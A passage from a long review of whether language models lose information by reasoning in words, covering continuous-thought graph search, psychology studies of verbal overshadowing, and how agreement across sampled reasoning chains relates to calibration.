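Zhu and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on ProsQA questions with routes of three or four steps. Coconut solved nearly all of them. Written reasoning solved about 75% in the same network and 83% in a twelve-layer network. They didn't test the pause-token or no-thought models that had matched Coconut in the earlier experiments. A two-layer network has much less room to trace a route internally than the twelve-layer GPT-2, so the thoughts may matter more here, but the accuracy figures alone can't show that they do.

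The better evidence comes from the vectors. The researchers took the dot product of each thought with the embedding of every node and averaged the results by type of node. These are the figures from one of three training runs, which all gave similar results:

| Type of node | Thought 1 | Thought 2 | Thought 3 | Thought 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet reachable | −0.37 | −0.26 | −0.09 | −0.25 |
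| Reachable | 3.59 | 1.55 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Reachable, at exactly this distance | 5.09 | 2.69 | 2.11 | 2.27 |
| On the correct route, at this distance | 6.41 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 9.48 |

Each row after the second is a subset of the one above it. The first thought looks much like the theory, with a clear gap between nodes one step away and those further off. By the fourth thought, the node on the correct route has a value of 9.48, while the average for all nodes at that distance, including that one, is 2.27. The trained network therefore concentrates increasingly on one node, whereas the construction weights every node equally.

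Training on correct routes could explain this preference. To test this, the researchers trained another model whose target at each stage was a random node at the right distance, whether or not it led to the answer. This model was also nearly perfect, and its thoughts showed a similar pattern. All of this evidence is observational, because the researchers didn't alter any thoughts to see whether the answers changed.

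### Why training might produce a blend

*Emergence of Superposition* (Zhu, Hao and colleagues, 2025), by the same six researchers, offers an explanation for why a network learns to store several routes when its training data contain only one per question. It tracks a number, μ, that measures how strongly a thought attends to arrows that start in its set. When μ is zero, the network can't distinguish the nodes that are one step away from the rest. When μ is very large, a node with two arrows coming from the set gets far more weight than a node with one, and the network commits to the node with two.

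Training raises μ at first, but they prove that it stops rising when the average number of incoming arrows, weighted by the network's predictions, equals the number for the correct next node. In the graph above, the correct node after A, B and C is E, which has one arrow from that set, while the dead end D has two. By their formula, μ stops at about 1.15, where the network assigns a probability of 23% to D, 12% to E, and most of the rest to nodes it has already visited. If μ kept growing, nearly all the probability would go to D and the network would lose the correct branch.

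The result depends on some rival node having more incoming arrows than the correct node. If none does, μ grows without limit. μ also grows without limit under a different training objective, which rewards the network for the total probability it puts on reachable nodes, however unevenly it spreads that probability.

The proof shows that training can teach a simplified network the step from one good blend to the next. It assumes that the first layer already copies correctly and that the previous thought is already an even blend, and it leaves the softmax out of the attention. In an experiment, an ordinary two-layer transformer reached 96.2% accuracy, and the measured counterpart of μ rose and then levelled off as predicted. Although the transformer was trained with at most two thoughts, it also expanded the set correctly at the third and fourth.

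A further theorem shows that, as training continues, the probability the network gives to the correct destination approaches 1, provided the last thought doesn't favour other nodes over that destination by more than it did in training. The network would avoid committing to one path during the search and then answer with near certainty, much as Hao described to Quanta Magazine. The certainty is justified on this task because the search has covered every branch.

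### A second problem: choosing signs

*Continuous Chain of Thought Enables Parallel Exploration and Reasoning* (Gozeten, Ildiz and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for arithmetic. The task is to put a plus or minus sign in front of each number in a list so that the total is as small as possible without being negative. For 2, 1 and 4, the answer is −2 − 1 + 4 = 1. A model that starts with +2 can do no better than 5, so the first sign determines whether it can succeed.

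Their continuous thoughts are averages of token embeddings, like soft tokens, and each token stands for a running total. After the first number, the thought contains 2 and −2, and after the second, it contains 3, 1, −1 and −3. They prove that a single-layer transformer can keep track of all the totals and pick the right one if its vectors have enough dimensions.

In experiments with four numbers, their continuous model scored 98.9%, against 92.6% for Coconut and 84.9% for written reasoning. The comparison is uneven because the continuous model learned from all sixteen combinations of signs, while the written-reasoning model learned only from the correct one. A program must first search the problem to produce such training data.

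The paper also studies a version that samples K tokens at each step and averages them. Under suitable conditions, one chain of these averages is as powerful as K ordinary chains with their results combined. This supports continuous reasoning as a way to save computation, but someone with enough computation to run K chains of words could get the same benefit.

### Why these problems are favourable cases

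In the graph above, the nodes one step from B or C are the nodes one step from B together with those one step from C, so one operation on the blend gives the same result as separate operations on its parts. This is not guaranteed for soft tokens in general.

In much other reasoning, later steps depend on which earlier assumption the model made. Suppose Anna could be the thief only if the clock was slow, and Ben only if it was right. A blend of "Anna", "Ben", "slow" and "right" doesn't record which suspect goes with which state of the clock. The network could reserve a separate direction for each combination, but twenty assumptions with two possibilities each make over a million combinations. The sign problem avoids this because the running total is all that matters about the earlier choices. *MUX* (2026) recasts the problem as reachability on a graph whose nodes each pair a running total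 with the count of numbers used so far, so both theorems concern the same kind of search.

Both problems also supply the possible moves in advance, and each state is a single token. A model working on a proof or a diagnosis has to think of the possible next steps itself, and each may take a sentence to express.

Even though suitable weights exist, training may not find them. Zhu and colleagues chose theirs by hand, and the network they trained only had to learn small graphs. *Training Continuous Chain of Thought Models* (Yerram, He and Choi, 2026) compared continuous and written reasoning on mathematics problems of increasing difficulty. The continuous methods stayed competitive with short, simplified solutions, but with realistic solutions of about 350 tokens, the best of them reached only about 40% of the accuracy of written reasoning.

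## The case from psychology that describing something can damage knowledge of it

The objections so far concern how a language model picks its words, but psychologists have raised an objection to language itself. People know many things that they can't easily put into words, such as what a face looks like, and describing these things can make that knowledge harder to use. If language models had the same problem, sampling many chains and averaging the answers wouldn't solve it, because every chain would still consist of words. The evidence comes from people, though, so whether it applies to models has to be tested separately.

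### A bank robber and eight photographs

In the first study of *Verbal overshadowing of visual memories* (Schooler and Engstler-Schooler, 1990), participants watched a short film of a staged bank robbery, then spent 20 minutes on an unrelated task. Half of them then wrote a description of the robber, while the other half listed US states and their capitals. Finally, everyone tried to pick the robber out from photographs of eight faces, including his. Of the people who had listed capitals, 63.6% chose the right face, compared with 38.6% of those who had described him.

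The two psychologists called this verbal overshadowing. According to *Thoughts Beyond Words* (Schooler, Ohlsson and Brooks, 1993), describing a colour also impaired memory for it in the 1990 experiments, but putting a spoken statement into words slightly improved memory for it.

Later studies usually found a smaller effect, and some found none. In 2001, Christian Meissner and John Brigham combined the results on faces in a meta-analysis and found a small but statistically reliable impairment. A later re-analysis of their data estimated the impairment at about 12 percentage points. That estimate may be too high, because the studies were small and more of them had significant results than expected for their size, which suggests that some nonsignificant results went unpublished.

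### Thirty-one laboratories and a mistake

In *Registered Replication Report*, Alogna, Attaya, Aucoin and colleagues (2014) repeated the experiment in 31 laboratories across ten countries, using the original film and photographs. Each laboratory registered its plan before collecting data. Participants spent five minutes either describing the robber or listing countries and their capitals.

Because of a mistake in the shared instructions, participants described the robber straight after the film and then did a crossword for 20 minutes, when the crossword should have come first. One of the laboratories noticed, and before anyone had analysed the results, the organisers decided to run a second experiment in the intended order. Twenty-two laboratories completed it. Together, the two experiments directly test the effect of timing, and the table compares them with the two 1990 studies that used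 similar orders. The last column gives the 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true effects that fit the data.

| Experiment | Order of events | Effect of describing, in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990, Study 1 | film, 20 minutes, description, line-up | −25 | −45 to −5 |
| 2014, 22 laboratories | film, 20 minutes, description, line-up | −16.3 | −20.5 to −12.1 |
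| 1990, Study 4 | film, description, 10 minutes, line-up | −22 | −44 to −1 |
| 2014, 31 laboratories | film, description, 20 minutes, line-up | −4.0 | −7.2 to −0.9 |

With the late description, all 22 laboratories found that describing the robber made people worse at recognising him, and the results varied no more than chance would produce. No single laboratory could distinguish the effect from zero with the early description, and it appeared only when the researchers pooled the data. Schooler (2014) wrote in a comment on the project that he had been wary of the early-description version because research since 1990 suggested its timing would weaken the effect.

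Overshadowing is therefore real, but its size depends heavily on when people describe the face. Changing the order altered both the delay before the description and the delay after it, so the experiments can't show which matters. Alogna and colleagues point out that witnesses rarely see a line-up immediately after giving a description, so if the effect requires that, the police needn't worry much. But witnesses usually describe a suspect some time after the crime, so if the delay before the description is the cause, the problem could affect most cases.

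Describers were more likely to reject the whole line-up, but no more likely to pick a wrong face. In an online version of the late-description experiment, 31% of describers said the robber was not present, compared with 16% of the others, and 23% of describers picked a wrong face, compared with 27% of the others. The laboratory results were similar. Rejecting all the faces was always an error because the robber was in every line-up. In a real case where the police had arrested the wrong man, the same reluctance to choose would protect him.

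Participants also rated their confidence from 1 to 7. Alogna and colleagues didn't pool these ratings, so we can't tell from their report whether describers realised they had become less accurate.

### From faces to insight problems

Other experiments extended the finding beyond faces. Timothy Wilson and Schooler asked people to taste and rate strawberry jams. Those who first wrote down reasons for their preferences agreed less with expert tasters than those who only gave ratings. *Post-encoding Verbalization Impairs Transfer on Artificial Grammar Tasks* (Fallshore and Schooler, 1993) reports that verbalization also harmed performance in a task where people learn hidden rules for combining letters. *Why do words hurt?*, a review by Chin and Schooler (2008), lists similar results for voices, music, wine and mushrooms.

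Schooler and colleagues tested whether words could also interfere with reasoning. They used insight problems. People have the knowledge to solve these problems, but usually get stuck until the answer comes to them suddenly. In one well-known example, a man dies in a car accident and his injured son is taken to hospital, where the doctor looks at the boy and says, "This child is my son!" The doctor is the boy's mother. Anyone who assumes the doctor is a man will get stuck, even though they know women can be doctors.

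In their first experiment, the researchers interrupted people working on such problems. Some wrote down their strategies while others did something unrelated, and those who wrote down their strategies solved fewer problems. A second experiment showed that the interruption itself had not helped the comparison group. In a third, people thought aloud as they worked, without instructions about what to report. They solved fewer insight problems than people who worked silently, but did just as well on problems requiring step-by-step logic.

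Schooler and colleagues suggest that people can report how they are using the facts they already have in mind, but not how their memory finds a fact they have overlooked. Talking may favour working with known facts at the expense of finding overlooked ones. It would not harm performance on logical problems, because people can report most of the steps they need. The harm on other problems resembles premature commitment, since the talker keeps working on an approach that leads nowhere. But in a fourth experiment, the harm remained when the researchers encouraged people to consider other approaches, so failing to look for alternatives probably doesn't explain it.

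### Three explanations

Schooler and Engstler-Schooler's original explanation was that describing a face creates a second, verbal memory of it, which then interferes with the visual one. A verbal memory is a poor substitute because the same words fit many faces. In *Let's talk about faces* (Tyler, Towler and colleagues, 2022), two people each saw one photograph and talked to decide whether the photographs showed the same person. They were right 72% of the time, compared with 81% for people who saw both photographs side by side. Nearly all the difference came from photographs of different people, where accuracy was 58% for those who talked and 77% for those who saw both photographs.

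If this explanation is correct, inaccurate descriptions should do more harm than accurate ones. Some evidence supports this prediction. Meissner, Brigham and Kelley found the largest effect when they made people fill 25 lines with description, even if they had to guess. Melcher and Schooler found that describing a wine impaired recognition in regular drinkers without training, but not in experts or people who didn't drink wine. Experts have the vocabulary to describe wine, and people who don't drink it presumably notice less to begin with. But many studies have found no relationship between the quality of a description and later recognition. The explanation also seems to imply that describing a face should impair recognition of only that face. Dodson, Johnson and Schooler (1997), in *The verbal overshadowing effect*, found that describing a different face, such as a parent's, also impaired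 recognition.

Schooler proposed a second explanation in *Verbalization produces a transfer inappropriate processing shift* (2002). People recognise a face as a whole but describe it feature by feature. Describing a face may lead them to keep examining faces feature by feature when they see the line-up. Their visual memory would be intact, but they would be comparing it with the photographs in the wrong way.

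This account predicts that describing anything could cause harm, that a task without any description could do the same, and that the effect should wear off. Macrae and Lewis tested the second prediction with large letters made of smaller ones. After the robbery film, people who named the small letters were worse at picking out the robber than a comparison group, and people who named the large letters were better. In line with the third prediction, Finger and Pezdek found that a delay after the description weakened the effect, and Finger later found that listening to music or working on a maze also weakened it.

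*Verbal overshadowing of face memory does occur in children too!* (Dehon, Vanootighem and Brédart, 2013) reports results that fit neither explanation well. In the first experiment, with 509 children and adults, 39% of those who described the face identified it correctly, compared with 63.9% of those who didn't. Accuracy was unrelated to the quality of the descriptions, contrary to the first explanation. It was also unrelated to whether a day passed between the stages of the experiment, contrary to the second, since a way of looking should wear off within a day.

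Clare and Lewandowsky offered a third explanation in 2004, that describing a face makes people more cautious, so they require a closer match before choosing anyone. This predicts that describers will do worse when the culprit is in the line-up, better when he is absent, and no differently when they have to choose a face. Clare and Lewandowsky found all three, and the extra "not present" answers in the 2014 replication are also consistent with this explanation. But two other studies found that describers did worse even when they had to choose, which a change in caution can't explain.

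The distinction matters for the question of belief because describers have become worse at judging which face is most likely to be the robber's only if the verbal memory interferes with the visual one. If they are just more cautious, they know as much as before but need to be surer before they pick a face.

Even then, "damage" may be too strong a word. In one of the 1990 experiments, the harm shrank when people had little time to choose. Brandimonte, Schooler and Gabbino (1997), in *Attenuating verbal overshadowing*, take this as support for the idea that the visual memory survives alongside the verbal one and that people reach the visual memory first. Dodson and colleagues found that telling people to beware of competing memories removed the impairment when they had been given someone else's description, but did not help people who had written the description themselves.

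The effect may also depend on mental imagery. Monzel, Handlogten and Reuter (2024), in *No verbal overshadowing in aphantasia*, found it in 70 ordinary participants but not in 61 people who can't form mental images. Chin and Schooler think the effect probably has different causes in different situations. *When do words hurt?* also argues for several processes, and adds that the demands of the final test can reverse the effect.

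### A neural network that can be overshadowed

*Why Verbalization of Non-Verbal Memory Reduces Recognition Accuracy* (Hatano, Ueno and colleagues, 2015) showed that the harm from describing an unrelated face isn't good evidence against the idea that a verbal memory competes with the visual one. The researchers built a small neural network that received a blurred picture of a face and learned to produce a clear picture of it and a set of verbal labels, such as "drooping eyes" or "long nose". Pictures and labels shared a single hidden layer of 20 units. They created 64 faces but used only eight combinations of labels, so every description fitted eight faces.

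The network learned 32 of the faces and then had to tell them apart from the other 32. The researchers measured a face's familiarity by how fully the network's picture units switched on or off, and counted the face as old if its familiarity passed a set threshold. Without any description, the network was right 65% of the time, about the same as people in the 1990 study. The researchers simulated a description by activating some labels before showing the face. When the labels fitted old and new faces equally well, accuracy fell to 50%, which is no better than guessing. When they fitted the old faces but not the new ones, accuracy was 66%, about the same as without a description.

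Labels for an irrelevant face also reduced accuracy to 50%. Words and pictures share the same hidden units in the network, which has no separate verbal mode to switch into. Activating the labels therefore changes the state from which the network begins processing the next picture, and this can interfere with recognition even if the labels describe someone else.

The network also shows why the quality of a description need not predict recognition. When all three labels fitted both the old face and the new one, accuracy was 50%. When two labels fitted the old face and one fitted the new, accuracy was 54%. When one fitted the old face and none fitted the new, it was 62%. Accuracy rose as the description of the old face got worse, because the labels also fitted the new faces less well. Studies that score descriptions only against the culprit's face can't detect this effect.

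The simulations show that these results can occur without a shift in processing, but people may still undergo one. The researchers also note that they tested recognition immediately after activating the labels, so the effect resembles priming, the short-lived influence of something a person has just encountered. The network's errors also differ from those in the 2014 replication. In the researchers' example of overshadowing, a description makes the network mistake a new face for an old one, whereas people who had described a face tended to reject every face.

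### Descriptions and confidence

Overshadowing experiments mainly measure accuracy. *Different types of facial description alter the confidence–accuracy relationship* (Weatherford, Carlson and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring calibration. In data collected in 2012 and 2013, 209 students looked at two sets of faces. After each face disappeared, they spent 30 seconds describing its features, describing the person's apparent character and attractiveness, or doing arithmetic, depending on their group. Later they judged which faces they had seen, rated their confidence from 1 to 6, and in some cases said which set a face came from.

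Describing the faces improved recognition. On the simpler of two tests, students who had described one of the sets scored about 0.74 on a measure where guessing would give zero, while those who had described neither scored 0.41. This result is compatible with the robbery experiments because the students described each face as soon as it disappeared and did a Sudoku before the test, and earlier research had linked that timing with little harm or even a benefit.

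Students who used more words about a face's features, such as "thin lips" or "wide nose", were more confident when they saw the face again, but they were no better at remembering which set it came from. Students who used more words about character remembered the set more accurately but were no more confident. The correlation between feature words and confidence was weak, at 0.12, which accounts for between 1 and 2% of the variation in confidence.

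The calibration scores are less clear. On the harder test, students had to accept faces from the first set and reject those from the second. The group that had described the first set by character was the best calibrated, with an error of 0.067, compared with 0.093 to 0.119 for the other groups. But on the simpler test, the students who had described nothing were the best calibrated. The students gave confidence ratings, not probabilities, so Weatherford and colleagues converted the ratings into percentages, treating 1 as 17%, 2 as 34% and so on. The scores partly reflect that conversion.

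### Why thinking aloud may be different

Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon reviewed many experiments in 1980 and 1984 and concluded that thinking aloud usually makes people slower but leaves their reasoning unchanged. In their view, problems arise when experimenters ask for information that people wouldn't otherwise attend to, such as reasons for their thoughts. A 2011 meta-analysis by Fox, Ericsson and Best also found that merely thinking aloud left performance essentially unchanged.

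Most of the overshadowing results are compatible with this. The witnesses to the robbery spent minutes describing a face in detail from memory, on request, rather than voicing thoughts as they occurred, and the jam tasters had to give reasons. The results on insight problems do conflict with it, because in one of the 1993 experiments people only thought aloud and still solved fewer problems.

Ericsson and Simon had cited a 1973 study by Weisberg and Suls as evidence that thinking aloud doesn't affect insight. Schooler and colleagues point out that 24% of participants in that study succeeded when they thought aloud and 44% when they were silent, although these figures come from separate experiments that differed in other ways. Later results have been mixed. According to *Dissociable Effects of Verbalization on Solving Insight and Non-Insight Problems* (2025), Fleck and Weisberg found that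 thinking aloud didn't change how many insight problems people solved. Gilhooly and colleagues found no special harm to performance on insight problems either, but thinking aloud somewhat impaired performance on spatial problems and somewhat improved it on verbal ones, whether or not they required insight.

Ball and colleagues found that people solved about as many insight problems when thinking aloud as when silent. People did better when they had to repeat a series of numbers or listen to someone recite digits. The researchers believe that people working in silence talk to themselves anyway, and that the numbers interrupted this inner speech. If so, comparing thinking aloud with silence underestimates the effect of words, because both groups are using them.

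*Dissociable Effects of Verbalization on Solving Insight and Non-Insight Problems* also reports a new experiment with 120 students. Half were given an insight problem, in which they had to make a drawing of a deer face another way by moving one of its five lines. The other half had to replace letters with numbers to make a sum correct. Speaking while working made the deer problem harder and the sum much easier. But the study used only one problem of each type, so something other than insight could explain the difference. The students who spoke also had to explain their procedure, and the experimenter prompted them whenever they were silent for 15 seconds. Ericsson and Simon had already warned that asking for explanations can change how people think, so the result doesn't settle whether thinking aloud is harmful on its own.

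## The case that many sampled chains keep what a single chain hides

The main defence of reasoning in words is that a language model, unlike a witness who has described a face, can start again from scratch. It can answer the same question any number of times, and no run has access to the others. Supporters of this defence accept that within a single chain the model usually settles on one answer and ends nearly certain of it, so they look for its uncertainty in the disagreements between chains.

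### Averaging over chains

The average over chains is also the chance that a model gives answer a when it reasons first. Each run writes one chain r and then an answer, so the probabilities of reaching a through each possible chain add up:

P̄(a|x) = Σ P(r|x) × P(a|x,r)

The bar distinguishes this from P(a|x), the probability without reasoning. The equation follows from the rules of probability and holds for any program that writes a chain and then an answer.

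Suppose 60% of a model's chains settle on answer A and 40% on B, and after each chain the model gives 98% to the answer it reached. The average for A is

0.6 × 0.98 + 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.596

Anyone who reads one chain sees near certainty, but across all its chains the model gives A only 59.6%.

Suppose that on questions like this one, A is right 60% of the time and B 40%. A single chain picks A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4, so it is right 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time, but its confidence is 98%. The average over many chains is off by less than half a percentage point. The equation doesn't guarantee this accuracy. If A were right only 20% of the time, the average would be about 40 points too high, and sampling more chains wouldn't correct it.

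Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit, and the answer in this example has 0.97. Once we know which chain the model wrote, only 0.14 bits remain. The other 0.83 bits come from not knowing which chain the model will write, so no measurement at the end of a single chain can detect them. Li and colleagues also distinguish uncertainty about a question from uncertainty given one chain.

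On this view, no single vector has to represent both A and B at once. The question and the network's weights determine the 60–40 split, so every chain starts from the same split. Estimating it takes a fair number of chains, since the standard error on the 60% is about 15 percentage points with ten chains and about 5 with a hundred.

### Voting

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) turned this into a practical method in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. They sample many chains, discard the reasoning and choose the most common answer. Because the model gives nearly all the probability to one answer by the end of each chain, each answer's share of the vote is close to its average probability across chains.

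In one question used by Wang and colleagues, a cyclist on a 60-mile trip stops after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the model must find the distance between the stops. When the model wrote the most probable token at every step, it subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40. Two sampled chains reached the correct answer, 25. In one, the model subtracted both distances from 60, and in the other, it worked out that the second stop was at mile 45. Wang and colleagues expect correct reasoning to reach the same answer, as it did here, and mistakes to lead to a variety of answers.

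Voting over 40 sampled chains per question raised the accuracy of Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM model on GSM8k from 56.5% to 74.4%. The share of chains that agreed with the final answer also tracked accuracy closely, so Wang and colleagues suggested treating low agreement as a sign of uncertainty in the model's answer.

They also tried weighting each vote by the probability of its text, which lowered accuracy to 59.9%. Sampling already draws chains in proportion to their probability, so weighting the votes this way counts it twice. Adjusting the weights for length brought accuracy back to 74.1%, but only because the adjusted weights were nearly equal for all chains, right or wrong. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) tested seven ways of weighting votes by confidence on eight newer models and five benchmarks. None of the 280 combinations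 reliably beat a plain vote.

Agreement also depends on which answers are counted as the same. If a program treats "1/2" and "0.5" as different, it splits the votes for the correct answer, which may then lose. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) shows that grouping equivalent answers can turn a vote that amplifies errors into one that reduces them.

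### What reasoning does to two measures of confidence

The best evidence that agreement among sampled responses preserves uncertainty comes from Welch and colleagues, who tested models that answer questions about images. They measured the models' confidence with and without a chain of thought, and measured agreement by sampling ten responses per question.

Their main score is the prediction rejection ratio, or PRR. If a user discards a model's answers one at a time, starting with the least confident, the error rate among the remaining answers should fall quickly when the confidence is informative. PRR compares this improvement with that of a perfect ranking, which places every wrong answer below every right one. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one scores 0.

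Suppose two of four answers are wrong, and answers are removed one at a time, starting with the least confident. Under a perfect ranking, the error rate goes from 1/2 to 1/3, then to 0, and stays there. If the order from least to most confident is wrong, right, wrong, right, the error rate goes from 1/2 to 1/3, back to 1/2 and then to 0. The improvements on 1/2 add up to 7/6 for the perfect ranking and 4/6 for the other. Dividing the second total by the first gives a PRR of about 0.57.

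Each cell in the table shows the PRR for Qwen3-VL-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, first without reasoning and then with it.

| Task | Accuracy of one response | PRR of answer-token probability | PRR of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual mathematics (MathVista) | 63.6% → 70.4% | 0.432 → 0.219 | 0.345 → 0.684 |
| Expert-level exam questions (MMMU-Pro) | 38.1% → 46.0% | 0.450 → 0.123 | 0.107 → 0.434 |
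| Questions that need outside knowledge (OK-VQA) | 55.9% → 52.1% | 0.525 → 0.241 | 0.436 → 0.478 |
| Breeds of cat and dog (Oxford-IIIT Pet) | 79.3% → 76.2% | 0.710 → 0.231 | 0.525 → 0.264 |

Three other models showed the same pattern. Reasoning made answer-token probability a worse guide in all 16 combinations of model and task, and it made agreement a better guide in all 12 combinations outside pet classification. In a version of Qwen3-VL-8B trained to reason, the contrast on MathVista was even greater, at 0.011 for answer-token probability and 0.767 for agreement.

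Taking several samples isn't enough by itself. Welch and colleagues also tested Monte Carlo sequence entropy, which averages the negative logarithm of each sampled answer's probability. With reasoning, each probability depends on the chain before it, so this measure estimates the 0.14 bits in the example above, not the 0.83. Reasoning lowered its PRR on MathVista from 0.440 to 0.279, though it still beat agreement in four of 20 combinations of model and task, including the reasoning-trained model on the exam questions.

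Pet classification is the clear exception. With reasoning, agreement among sampled answers became a worse guide to which answers were correct in all four models, and much worse in three. Naming a breed depends mostly on what the animal looks like, and reasoning lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on this task. Yet even on pets, the calibration error of agreement fell from 0.143 to 0.103 in that model. The share of samples that agreed was closer to the actual accuracy overall, but less useful for spotting wrong answers.

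In 13 of Welch and colleagues' 16 combinations, however, the answer-token probability of a model that answered at once had a higher PRR than agreement among ten reasoned responses. For Qwen3-VL-8B on OK-VQA, for example, the PRRs were 0.525 and 0.478. This may be partly because agreement among ten responses can take only ten values, so many questions tie. Models also make different errors when they reason, and the errors that remain may be harder to detect. Sampling recovers much of the ability to predict errors that answer-token probability loses under reasoning, but on most of these tasks the probability from a model that answered at once predicted errors better. Reasoning was still usually worthwhile on MathVista, where it raised accuracy.

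### Why every chain ends so sure

Welch and colleagues blame implicit answer conditioning, in which the chain makes the coming answer easy to predict. They found that the answer's probability rose along the chain at almost the same rate for right and wrong answers, so the rise adds confidence without helping to tell them apart.

Chain length doesn't explain the effect, because longer chains went with lower confidence. Confidence was higher when the chain mentioned the final answer more often, even among wrong answers. Agreement was almost unrelated to the number of mentions.

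To test whether the mentions cause the confidence, the researchers took 3,900 OK-VQA questions where the answer appeared in the chain. They masked every appearance and recalculated the probability of the same final answer, so accuracy couldn't change. PRR rose from 0.141 to 0.475, close to the 0.498 the model scored without reasoning. Masking the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.210. So on these questions, most of the damage came from the answer already being in the chain. The result is less clear in mathematics, where masking the answer also helped but masking random tokens did considerable harm, perhaps because it removed steps the solution needed.

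Text-only models behave similarly. In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026) sampled 64 chains per question from three Qwen3 models, using questions that tested common sense or asked whether a message was safe. Depending on the model and task, 94.6% to 99.9% of chains ended with a probability above 0.99 on the final answer, so the 98% in the worked example is, if anything, too low.

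Yaldiz and colleagues then replaced a model's chain with one that had led to a different answer on another question. The model switched to the new chain's answer in 92 to 100% of cases, again with near certainty. The final probability reflects what the chain concluded and hardly depends on the question. It can even mislead, as in the smaller of two Qwen3 models that Althoubi tested, where a higher answer-token probability went with correct answers when reasoning was off but with wrong answers when it was on.

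### When the chains hardly differ

The averaging defence fails if a model writes the same chain every time, as it does under greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. A model split 60–40 between A and B then gives A a probability of 98% on every run and never answers B.

Sampling makes a single chain less accurate, so a vote has to make up that loss before it can improve on greedy decoding. Wang and colleagues found that one sampled chain from UL2, a model with 20 billion parameters, was right 19.7% of the time on a set of algebra questions, compared with 23.6% for greedy decoding. A vote among five sampled chains was right 24.9% of the time.

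A setting called temperature covers the range in between. The software raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results, so a temperature below 1 shifts probability toward the likelier tokens. At T = 0.5, a 60–40 choice between two tokens becomes 69–31. Wang and colleagues used temperatures of 0.5 and 0.7, while Welch and colleagues used 0.7 to 1.0. Agreement depends on these settings as well as on the model, so 80% agreement in one study needn't mean the same as 80% in another.

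Training can also remove the variety. Developers commonly train reasoning models by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes the successful text more probable. Suppose again that A is right on 60% of similar questions, and the model can't tell which ones. If it answers A with probability q, its expected reward is

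0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q

The expected reward is highest when q is 1, meaning that every chain answers A. The reward is then 0.60, compared with 0.52 for the 60–40 split that made the average well calibrated. Training that rewards only correct answers therefore favours a model whose chains all agree, even though they are right only 60% of the time. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) describes overconfidence as a structural consequence of this kind of training. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) reviews evidence that outputs can collapse towards one dominant pattern.

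Models in use haven't reached that limit. On MathVista, agreement among sampled chains had a calibration error of 0.082 in the reasoning-trained version of Qwen3-VL-8B and 0.135 in the ordinary version when it reasoned on request. So the training left enough variety among the chains for agreement to be useful.

Althoubi measured the narrowing directly in two Qwen3 models that can answer with reasoning switched on or off, sampling eight responses per problem. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match with reasoning on. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the chance of a match rose from 38% to 51% in the smaller model, and the number of distinct answers fell from 522 to 339. The pattern held when Althoubi compared only problems that the model got wrong at least twice in both modes. Each model used the same weights in both modes but had been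 trained for each one, so the experiment can't separate the effect of writing a chain from the effect of that training.

Reasoning also made errors rarer, cutting the average share of problems with fewer than half the responses right from 36.9% to 13.6%. Voting removed about a quarter of single-response errors on MATH-500 in both reasoning and non-reasoning models, as the drop in errors and the increase in matching wrong answers roughly cancelled out. Agreement is still less useful for detecting the remaining errors, because more of the wrong answers match.

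### Agreement on a wrong answer

If 40% of chains reach the right answer and the other 60% share the same wrong one, a majority vote of nine chains is right 27% of the time, and a vote of 41 chains about 10%. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) proves that the vote converges on the most common answer as more chains are sampled, so accuracy on such a question falls towards zero.

Wrong answers often outvote correct ones. Li and Long (2026), in *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling*, found that this happened on more than a quarter of MATH-500 problems, both for OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini and for a small Qwen model. They conclude that, without labelled answers, agreement among chains certifies that an answer is stable, not that it is correct. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) found that a vote among 64 chains did worse than a single chain on most problems in a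 hard science test. According to Althoubi's summary of that work, the share was 56.6% for one model and 65.7% for another. The dissenting chains were also as confident in their answers as the majority, so their probabilities didn't indicate which answer was right.

This is a stronger objection to voting than to averaging. In the example, the share for the wrong answer stays near 60% however many chains we sample. Voting turns that share into a single answer, but a user who looks at the share can see that the model's answers are split. The objection seriously weakens the case for averaging only when nearly every chain gives the same wrong answer.

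Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, looked for such cases in trivia and science questions. They counted an error as self-consistent if 15 sampled responses all meant the same as the model's greedy answer. As models grew larger, other errors became much rarer, but self-consistent errors stayed about as common or became slightly more common. For Llama-3.1-8B on the science questions, they also tested how well differences in meaning among the samples could separate right answers from errors. The AUROC was 0.46 for self-consistent errors, slightly worse than guessing, and 0.88 for other errors. The low score is expected, since the samples never differ in meaning for self-consistent errors but sometimes do for right answers.

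Sampling from a different model may reveal self-consistent errors. When Qwen2.5-14B made such an error, Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same one only 9.6% of the time. Tan and colleagues detected more of these errors when they combined hidden states from the original model and a second one. But the second model adds information that the first model's chains don't contain, so relying on it means accepting that averaging those chains isn't always enough.

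### A right path that few chains take

Graph search, which a blended thought has been proven able to do, is another hard case for sampling. If a problem has four choices at each of four steps and only one successful route, a chain that chooses at random finds that route once in 256 attempts on average. Forty such chains have about a 14% chance of finding it, while an ideal blended thought would follow every branch and find it in four steps.

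Even when one chain finds the route, it has only one of forty votes. *When More Sampling Hurts* therefore separates coverage, which means at least one attempt is right, from the accuracy of the vote. Coverage can keep rising with more samples while the vote gets worse. Coverage is enough if a program can check each answer, though this may not be possible for a medical diagnosis. With such a check, many chains that each take little compute may do as well as a more elaborate search.

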